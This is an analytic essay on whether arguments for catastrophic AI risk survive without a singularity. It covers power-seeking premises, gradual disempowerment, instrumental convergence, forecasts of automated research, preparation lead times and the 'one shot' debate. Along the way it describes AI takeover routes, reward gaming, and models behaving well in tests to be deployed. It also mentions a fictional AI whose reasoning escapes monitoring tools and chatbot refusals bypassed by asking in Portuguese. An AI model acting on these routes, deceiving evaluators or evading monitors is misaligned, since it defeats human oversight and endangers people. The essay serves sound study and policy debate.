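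Premise 1 is the only premise that requires a particular amount of progress, and it requires much less than a singularity. A system could qualify by outperforming people at hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, without outperforming them at everything. The premise would fail if progress stalled below that level until 2070, but Thorstad's growth objections do not imply such a stall. Given how quickly AI has improved since 2021, the 65 percent probability assigned to premise 1 now looks low. Raising it to 100 percent and keeping the other premises' probabilities the same would bring the product of all the probabilities to about 8 percent.

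Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a very fast takeoff, a large lead for one group or self-improving AI, though he thinks each could make the danger worse. It also does not depend on one system dominating the world. No single human rules the planet, yet chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them, and people could end up in the same position among many competing AI systems.

The speed of progress still affects the probability, mostly through premise 5. A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith sees a very big difference between damage on that scale and the loss of all human power, especially if the takeoff is slow. If slow growth halved the 40 percent probability for premise 5, the original product would fall from about 5 percent to about 2.6 percent, which is still a serious risk.

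### How AI could gain power

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate arguments. They divide the problem of power-seeking into four questions: why AI would seek power, why it would succeed, why its success would be catastrophic, and why people would build and use such systems anyway.

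Growth matters most to whether AI would succeed in gaining power, and Bales and colleagues describe three ways it could. An AI might be so much more capable than people that it could outwit them, and a singularity would support the argument most in this case. AI systems might also win by numbers, since software is easy to copy and a large population of cooperating copies could gain a lot of power together. Or people might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as an army might do by giving AI control of its drones. The second and third ways don't require AI to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, so both are possible if progress only speeds up by a constant factor, or continues at the present trend for long enough.

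The reasons to expect dangerous goals do not depend on growth either. Developers often train AI by rewarding it for good results, and the reward may not match what they want. One system, rewarded for collecting points in a boat-racing game, learned to score by steering in circles without winning the race. Even with the right reward, a system may learn a goal that leads it to behave badly in new surroundings. Another system learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These failures were harmless, but Bales and colleagues argue that similar ones in a far more capable system could be hard to foresee. If a system behaved well in tests so that people would deploy it, its developers might not find the problem until it was too late.

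The philosopher Leonard Dung uses similar reasons to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung's argument has five premises. Humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and if people can build such AI, they will. Some of that AI will be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its designers wanted. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and any that tries will succeed.

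Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This makes the last premise true almost by definition, so any doubt about whether AI could overpower people applies to the first premise, that AI will become this capable. Dung defends the first premise by projecting existing trends in computing power, without assuming an intelligence explosion. On the estimate Dung uses, the computing power available for training the largest models grows about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. Dung argues that growth at the present trend would be enough even without superintelligence, because AI could work much faster than people, never tire, and run as hundreds of thousands of copies.

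The weaker part of Dung's argument is the certainty of its conclusion. The premises form a chain, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each of the first four premises 80 percent and the last 100 percent would have reason to conclude only that the probability of disempowerment is at least about 41 percent.

### Losing power without a takeover

Humanity might also lose power without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

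In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make things that people want largely because people earn money to buy them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve human customers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens some power over them. States that live mainly on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less. A government with AI soldiers and police would not have to worry about them refusing orders, and could stop protests before they grew. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that badly harms those who hold it tends to disappear along with their communities. An ideology that spread among AI systems could survive without human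 communities.

Competition would drive these changes, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Attempts to protect people in one area could also weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. They consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss of human potential, although someone who cares mainly about living standards might not.

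The argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost every kind of work. This is a broader requirement than Carlsmith's, but it has no deadline. Growth at the present trend would be enough, and slower growth might be too, if it did not stop too soon. A constant speed-up would make the problem harder, since laws and institutions would have less time to adapt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out social conflict. These scenarios describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that could slow it, such as people organising against it. Jedlička expects these forces to be strong enough to redirect or even reverse the spread of AI, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI arrives.

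Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while AI made resistance less effective. This explains how resistance could fail but gives no reason to expect that it would, so the objection is still a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen as smoothly as they describe. Slow growth should strengthen the objection, because opponents would have longer to act while companies and governments still needed their labour.

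### Whether AI would want that much power

Arguments that depend on AI seizing power face another objection, which would matter even if AI improved as fast as Bostrom's model predicts. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

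An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. For an existential catastrophe to occur, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls the claim that many intelligent agents would probably behave this way "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit."

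The usual informal argument for this claim is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad agrees that they probably will be to some extent, but the argument works only if the misalignment is severe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. Thorstad thinks that the usual examples, many of which come from very simple systems, do not make severe misalignment likely. In a standard thought experiment, an AI gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

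The answer shows that a model can understand the purpose of its instructions. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable model would do, because a system can understand human values without adopting them, as Krakovna pointed out in 2015.

There are also formal arguments. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows roughly that having more options is useful for most possible sets of goals. Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutting down is best in only two of them, so in this sense most sets of goals favour staying on.

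Thorstad makes three objections to using this result as evidence of catastrophe:

- An AI that avoids being shut down does not necessarily want to disempower humanity. It may want to stay on so that it can help people.
- The result depends on how one counts the options. If shutdown led to a large network of harmless states, in which the AI did nothing but count sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most AI systems would go there and stay.
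- Counting possible goals does not tell us which goals training will produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but this does not make an ordinary person likely to harm her.

These objections show that the arguments are incomplete, but they do not show that AI will be safe, and Thorstad does not claim that they do.

One reply comes from the review by Bales and colleagues, who note that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. The danger would then not depend on instrumental convergence. This reply only partly succeeds, because a government that tells an AI to defeat an enemy does not want it to disempower everyone. Someone who wanted to rule the world might give an AI a goal much closer to that, but then the danger would come largely from human misuse. Thorstad's objection also does not affect the gradual scenario,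 which does not require any AI to seek power.

### Measuring how much support a conclusion loses

Several arguments for catastrophe do without the singularity hypothesis, so refuting the hypothesis would not bring the probability of catastrophe down to zero. How far the probability should fall depends on how much more likely catastrophe would be with a singularity than without one. A standard rule of probability makes this exact:

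P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × (1 − P(S))

C is the conclusion in question and S is the singularity hypothesis. P(S) is the probability that S is true, P(C given S) is the probability of C if S is true, and P(C given not-S) is the probability of C if S is false.

Suppose someone reads Thorstad's growth objections and lowers P(S) from 0.5 to 0.05. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

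| Conclusion | P(C given S) | P(C given not-S) | P(C) when P(S) is 0.5 | P(C) when P(S) is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | about 0.21 |
| One AI system takes over | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The probability of catastrophe barely changes, while the probability of takeover by one system falls by more than half. Each drop equals the gap between the two conditional probabilities multiplied by the fall in P(S), which is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for catastrophe and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for takeover. Someone can therefore be right that catastrophic risk survives without a singularity and still need to become much less confident about other conclusions they drew from the singularity hypothesis.

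This calculation assumes that the evidence against a singularity changes nothing else, which may be false. "Not-S" covers several possibilities, including a constant speed-up and growth at or below the present trend. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 with a constant speed-up and 0.1 with the present trend, and the two are equally likely if there is no singularity. The average is 0.2, as in the table. The bottleneck objection gives little reason to change this average, since it leaves room for a large speed-up. But if steeply diminishing returns made the present trend three times as likely as the speed-up, the average would fall to 0.15, and the overall probability of catastrophe would fall from 0.25 to about 0.16.

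## Whether action is still extremely urgent

An action is urgent when doing it later would be much worse than doing it now. How urgent it is to prepare for dangerous AI depends on when such AI arrives, how long the transition to far greater ability lasts, how long countermeasures take to prepare, and what people would gain by waiting.

All but the last fit into a simple sum, which gives the number of years people can wait before they start work on a particular measure:

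slack = A + uD − L

Here A is the number of years until the transition begins, D is the number of years it lasts, and u is the fraction of the transition that people can use to prepare. L is the number of years the measure takes to prepare. If the slack is zero or less, people have no time to spare.

Suppose a measure takes five years to prepare and the transition begins in ten. If the transition lasts a week, people can wait about five years before starting. If it lasts four years and they can use half of that time to prepare, they can wait seven. But if the transition begins in only two years, people should start at once in both cases, and they will probably finish about three years late for the one-week transition and one year late for the four-year transition.

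Thorstad's growth objections mainly affect D, because slower growth makes the transition longer. They affect A only for people who expect dangerous AI soon because they think AI will speed up its own development. They have little effect on L, because the pattern of AI growth does not change how long a parliament takes to pass a law. In the example, ruling out a one-week transition adds two years of slack, which changes what people should do only if the slack was already close to zero.

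### Thorstad's reasons for waiting

Thorstad argues that anyone who gives up the singularity hypothesis and places the danger further in the future has to work harder to explain why people should act today. Carlsmith's argument, for example, covers the whole period up to 2070. Thorstad does not claim that dangerous AI is far away, and he cites two surveys of AI researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about the middle of the century.

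One reason for waiting is that early safety work may turn out to be useless. Thorstad's example is the expert system, an older kind of AI that reasoned from hand-written logical rules. An engineer could try to make such a system safe by checking its rules one by one, but this would help little with today's deep learning systems, which learn from data and have no list of rules to check. If dangerous AI is decades away, it may differ just as much from today's systems.

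Thorstad's other reason is that later generations may be better placed to do the work. They will know more about the AI they face and have more money to spend on it. If all goes well, they will also have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, competing for that money. The financial gain can be large, since a fund that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows more than fourfold in thirty years.

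Thorstad makes a similar point about windfall clauses, agreements that would bind technology companies to share profits above a certain level. According to leading theories of economic growth, very rapid progress in AI would cause runaway growth. A few companies could come to control most of the world's wealth, while workers competing with machines might be unable to earn enough to live on. If the singularity hypothesis is true, he thinks windfall clauses deserve "herculean efforts" today. If AI develops more slowly or less dramatically, they remain a sensible idea, but passing them becomes less urgent and less valuable.

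Waiting is also risky, because the danger may arrive before the delayed measure is ready. As a rough rule, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the measure by a larger percentage than the chance that the delay makes it too late. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next fifty years, that chance is about 2 percent, and a year of extra knowledge could easily improve the measure by more than that. If it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next five years, the chance is 20 percent, and few measures improve that much in a year. Thorstad's argument therefore gets weaker quickly as the expected date gets closer, and if that date is 2040, the richer and wiser successors are mostly people who are already adults.

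The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of work than to others. Research on how to control one particular design of AI may not outlast the design. Training safety researchers, protecting AI companies from theft and building government agencies that understand AI would probably still be useful if the technology changed. And successors will be better informed only if somebody does some of the research before them.

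Delay may even make windfall clauses harder to secure. A company gives up little by promising to share enormous profits that it will probably never earn. Once those profits are in sight, the promise becomes expensive, and the company has more money to resist it. Slower growth lowers the stakes, as Thorstad holds, but it may still be best to get such promises early.

### Why a slow takeoff can bring large effects sooner

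The speed of a takeoff and its date are separate questions. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the claim that general AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that explosive progress will follow. People often conflate these two claims about speed, and Thorstad's objections are mostly to the second. Someone could reject both and still expect human-level AI within five years.

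Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slow takeoff, which is usually thought to give people more time, also means AI has large effects sooner. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of general AI first. Those versions would transform the world almost as much, with economic growth nearly as fast and military abilities nearly as great. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the world could look fairly normal until shortly before one project pulls far ahead.

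Christiano's argument depends on holding the date of superintelligence fixed. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035. With a fast takeoff, life in 2033 might look much as it does now, while with a slow one, AI might already be transforming the economy in 2031. The slow takeoff would bring the upheaval about four years earlier. But if the objections to fast growth also delay superintelligence to 2045, the upheaval begins around 2041, later than the fast takeoff would have happened. So the argument shows that a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee plenty of time, but not that slower growth makes action more urgent.

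A "slow" takeoff would still be fast by the standards of governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model by Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress in this model is gradual, but the whole process takes no more than about four years, the length of one American presidential term.

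Sceptics can reply that AI may become very capable without changing society quickly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends the view that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will spread gradually as people and organisations adapt to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he holds that this view is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Evidence against such a discontinuity would make it more likely that society has time to adjust even after very capable systems exist. This is more reassuring about jobs, where employers have to reorganise their work around AI, than about systems that could attack computer networks, since an attacker does not have to wait for other people to adopt them.

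Christiano no longer expects ample warning. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so superintelligence that soon would come before most of the economic change that the 2018 essay expected to see first. A possible explanation is that AI companies are applying AI to their own research before the rest of the economy has adapted to it. People who wait for unmistakable economic signs before acting could therefore wait too long.

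### Which forecasts depend on self-improvement

The growth objections should change a forecast only to the extent that it relies on self-improvement. The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress greatly. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

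Some of Lifland and colleagues' methods extend recent trends. One extends the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, in a straight line and gives a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Another extends Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. None of these methods includes any further speed-up from more automation. A fuller model that does include it gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later when they also account for how small the speed-up was in May.

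*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates from the staff estimates. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one to get the excess over no speed-up, and calculates how quickly that excess doubles. In a hypothetical example where AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, the excess reaches 8 after two years, and programmers are nine times as fast. The forecast then depends on how large a speed-up counts as full automation, and on whether the doubling continues that far.

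Even the plain extrapolations include some self-improvement, because they start from a pace that AI has already raised. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace fell back to what it was in 2024 and most of 2025, about half the present rate, the remaining progress would take roughly twice as long. Removing self-improvement entirely would thus move a forecast of the superhuman researcher from the end of 2027 to early 2029.

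This calculation is reliable only if the straight line it starts from is. Research taste is hard to measure, and the experiments on open-ended research described earlier found that AI was still poor at it. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The group's dates have also moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

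The forecast about top experts relies much more on self-improvement. The trend methods only just reach a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, so for AI to surpass the best people in every field by then, the automated researchers would have to produce years of progress within months. Someone persuaded by Thorstad should lower the 35 to 65 percent forecast considerably but change the date for automated research much less.

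The same distinction explains most of a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil attributes the gap to how much each believes in the software feedback loop described earlier, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Since Erdil already doubts that the loop is strong, refuting it would remove most of the 20 percent but barely change the 2040 date.

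Patel's forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) also depends on the loop. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would compress so much progress into a single year. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast a less demanding milestone, "Minimal AGI", which is an AI with roughly the range of mental abilities that people typically have. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) that Legg puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure.

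| Forecast | Does it depend on AI speeding up its own development? |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Partly. Without any speed-up from AI, the date moves to about early 2029. |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35 to 65 percent chance of AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 | Yes, heavily. |
| Christiano: about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year | Yes, heavily. |
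| Patel: AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Yes, heavily. |
| Erdil: about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 | Yes. |
| Erdil: even odds of full automation by 2040 | Much less. |
| Legg: 65 percent chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 | Not necessarily. AI could reach this level on trend. |

Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to expect the earlier dates in this range. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted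 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the highest importance until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

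Todd's main mistake was often predicting progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it did. The mistake had little to do with self-improvement. People who had simply extended the new trend, with no theory of recursive self-improvement, would have done better than most experts.

Progress has been slower than some forecasts, however. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably strong arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours. AI fell well short of that level, although progress was faster than in earlier years: METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in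 February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if spending on computing power grew more slowly.

The forecasts that proved too slow were also mostly about tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. This record supports early dates for AI that is very good at mathematics, programming and perhaps hacking more strongly than early dates for AI that can outmanoeuvre governments, which would also need good judgment in unfamiliar situations.

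### How long preparation takes

A recent arms negotiation shows how slow international agreement can be. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts now have two years to draw up a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). If talks on advanced AI began today and went at the same pace, governments would agree in late 2039 to start drafting and would have a text by late 2041. That is after Erdil's median date for full automation, which is one of the later forecasts.

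Much of that delay came from disagreement, which a frightening event might overcome. Russia resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Negotiations can take thirteen years when major powers see no emergency. A slow transition could help by giving governments evidence they could agree on, if they noticed it and had already done the groundwork.

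National laws are quicker, but they have built-in delays too. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028. That is after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher, but about half a year before early 2029, the date that results when self-improvement is removed from the forecast. Whether prompt action on a measure like this would be soon enough therefore depends on which side of the growth dispute is right. A delay of several years would be too long under either assumption.

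Christiano's case for acting early rests on a different lead time, the time it takes to secure AI companies against spies. Companies may want to slow down if their systems start to behave dangerously. But if a rival country could steal a model, or the methods for building it, slowing down would let the rival get ahead. Christiano therefore thinks that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. A company cannot easily add that protection during a crisis. Nobody knows how long the necessary safety research will take. Patel reports that Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

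Some measures can be more urgent than others. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A pause gives up benefits, and people might make better use of it later, when the systems they need to study exist. Planning for a pause gives up much less and keeps the option open. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a sensible plan, and that their probabilities do not differ enough to change this. On Erdil's figures, the chance of an explosion is about 10 percent a year until 2029. By the rule above, delaying the plan by a year would be worthwhile only if it improved the plan by more than about a tenth.

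### How urgent action is in each growth case

If growth is singular, almost every safeguard has to be ready before the transition starts, and trend forecasts of automated research by 2029 or earlier make that work extremely urgent. Ruling out singular growth removes the fear that everything will be settled within days, so people who were rushing only for that reason can relax somewhat. But ruling it out does not change when AI could begin doing most of the research.

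If growth is super-exponential and later levels off, action is almost as urgent as it would be under singular growth. The urgency depends on how far AI advances in the year or two it takes to prepare a law or a safety project, and a much later slowdown makes little difference to that. People might have months rather than days to act, which is enough time to change how a company tests and releases its models but too little to set up a new regulator.

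Most of the urgency also remains under a constant speed-up, because AI progress gets faster while governments don't. If progress runs at twice its old rate, an 18-month delay before a law takes effect covers three years of progress at the old rate. If it runs at ten times the old rate, the delay covers fifteen. The speed-up also brings the arrival date closer, which leaves less time to prepare. Since this argument needs no intelligence explosion and survives most of Thorstad's objections, it is now the strongest reason to treat preparation as extremely urgent.

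If growth returns to the trend of 2024 and 2025, how urgent action is depends on the policy measure. Dangerous AI could still arrive around 2030 if the extrapolations are right, or around 2040 if Erdil is right. Treaties and security against theft take long enough that people should start on them now in either case. Laws with a lead time of two or three years can wait a little if the date is 2040, but hardly at all if it is 2030. Windfall clauses and work that depends on the details of future systems can reasonably have lower priority. If growth falls well below that trend and dangerous AI moves to the second half of the century, Thorstad's case for waiting is mostly right. A modest research programme to preserve knowledge and monitor the trend for changes would then be better than a crash effort.

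## Whether there would be few chances to correct mistakes

Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by letting it fail while the failures are still small, finding out what went wrong and trying again. Many people who worry about AI think that nobody will be able to do this with superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known statement of this view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get one chance to align a superintelligence, meaning to give it goals compatible with human survival, and that people will fail with anything like present methods.

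### The one-shot argument

In the chapter that makes this case, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to three kinds of engineering. Kraus (2025) summarises the comparisons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. A space probe's defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it for repairs. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction that feeds itself can escalate faster than the operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent who searches for the rare case the designers missed, and a superintelligent system could itself be that opponent.

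Part of the argument is true almost by definition, because nobody can make a second attempt if the first one kills everyone. That is true of anything irreversible, but how dangerous a single attempt is depends on how much people can learn beforehand. A person's first parachute jump can also be fatal, yet most first-time jumpers survive because other people have tested parachutes many thousands of times.

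There are two reasons to think people would learn too little from early AI failures. First, AI might pass so quickly from its first serious faults to fatal ones that nobody would have time to find and fix anything in between. Second, the failures of weaker systems might reveal too little about stronger ones. A method that keeps an AI safe while it is too weak to take over the world might stop working on one strong enough to do so, even if decades separated the two.

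Only the first reason, lack of time, depends on growth. Giving up the singularity hypothesis removes most of the support from that reason, but none of the support from weaker systems being poor guides to stronger ones.

### How many corrections fit

A simple example shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose AI's faults become serious but survivable when it reaches 10 times some starting level, and fatal at 1,000 times the starting level. Suppose people need six months to notice a fault, find its cause and release a corrected system.

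Going from 10 to 1,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the number of corrections that fit is 6.6 times the doubling time in months, divided by six.

| How AI grows | Time to go from 10 to 1,000 | Rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | About 10 years | About 20 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | About 2 years | About 4 |
| Hyperbola that would reach infinity at 18 months | Under 2 months | None |

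The hyperbola, which has the same end date as Bostrom's, gives no chance to correct anything because almost all of its growth comes at the end. It first doubles after nine months, reaches 10 after a little over sixteen, and passes 1,000 about thirteen hours before the end of the eighteenth month. People would have more than a year to watch the system improve, but it would not yet have serious faults during that time.

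The levels in the example stand only for the distance between the first useful warning and the last chance to act on it. They don't measure intelligence, and nobody knows where on any scale AI becomes dangerous or unstoppable. The distance could also be much shorter. If faults became fatal at level 40 instead of 1,000, there would be only two doublings after the first warning. Doubling every 18 months would then leave six rounds, and doubling every 3.6 months would leave one. The 3.6-month figure is close to the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon.

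The time a correction takes could also change. If AI sped up safety work and AI progress by the same factor, the number of rounds would stay the same. Some steps would probably not keep up, because people have to wait for a fault to appear, and companies have to agree to delay a product while they fix it. If corrections still took six months, Ord's tenfold speed-up would cut the twenty rounds in the first row to two.

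Rejecting singular growth therefore raises the number of possible corrections from none to between about two and about two dozen. Anyone who expected only one chance, solely because there would be no time for more, should give up that belief. At the faster rates, they could still reasonably expect few chances.

### The dispute over gradual progress

In 2025, critics and defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares argued about whether gradual progress would give humanity more than one chance. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book in the magazine Asterisk, called fast takeoff central to the book and complained that they hardly defend it. Collier worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she thought their claim that humanity gets only one chance relied on a hidden assumption that present systems are too different from a superintelligence for us to learn anything about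 it by studying them. She concluded that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the ability of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it had been between the two for years. People had corrected some faults in that time. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist. By the time of Collier's review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. Collier agreed that the methods that fixed it might not work on much more capable systems, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed them.

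Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. (IABIED abbreviates the book's title.) The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and its authors deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until humanity has already lost.

Harms also denied that practice on weaker systems counts as an extra attempt. If astronomers discovered an asteroid heading for Earth too late for more than one mission, humanity would have only one chance to deflect it, even though engineers had learned a great deal from earlier space flights. Similarly, a weak AI that tries to take over and fails may provide useful information, but not experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms agreed that a long, slow period of living with weaker AI would help, and supports rules to slow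 development for that reason.

Harms gave a further reason to doubt lessons drawn from weaker systems. An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by planning to, so the first system strong enough to succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. Harms was unsure whether this would happen and did not base the argument on it.

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their case doesn't depend on AI rapidly improving itself, though they think this fairly likely. It depends only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They add that there may be thresholds beyond which progress suddenly matters much more. Humanity's ancestors, for example, went millions of years without leaving Earth before people flew to the Moon.

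Collier conceded part of this in her reply on LessWrong. She said she had conflated several ideas, including an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, and had inaccurately used the most extreme wording. The current version of her review refers to a fast takeoff in some places where Harms had quoted it as referring to an intelligence explosion. But she still held that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first truly dangerous one.

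Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares claim certainty. They set out to show that present methods will fail, and she thought they showed only that the methods might. She did not think that gradual progress guarantees safety, and she would have agreed that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

Collier used the Sable story as evidence. In the story, a company leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and its thoughts drift into a form that the company's monitoring tools can no longer read. She argued that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, what people learned from controlling those models should help them control Sable. If it does not help, something must have changed abruptly. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. If there is a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but could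 not defeat humanity alone, people would have time to respond.

Other participants answered that steady improvement can make a safeguard fail suddenly. One of them imagined an earnest AI supervised by an overseer with no sense of humour. If the AI learned sarcasm, the overseer could still read every word without knowing what the AI meant. Another quoted an example from the book. Companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

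These examples weaken Collier's revised claim, because a safeguard can break without any jump in ability, but they do not establish that there is only one shot. People found the Portuguese loophole in chatbots that could not have taken over anything, which gave the companies a chance to close it. For there to be only one shot, the important safeguards would have to first fail in a system already strong enough to make the failure permanent. Kraus objects that the book gives no clear reason to expect a sharp line between AI that people can study safely and AI already too powerful to stop.

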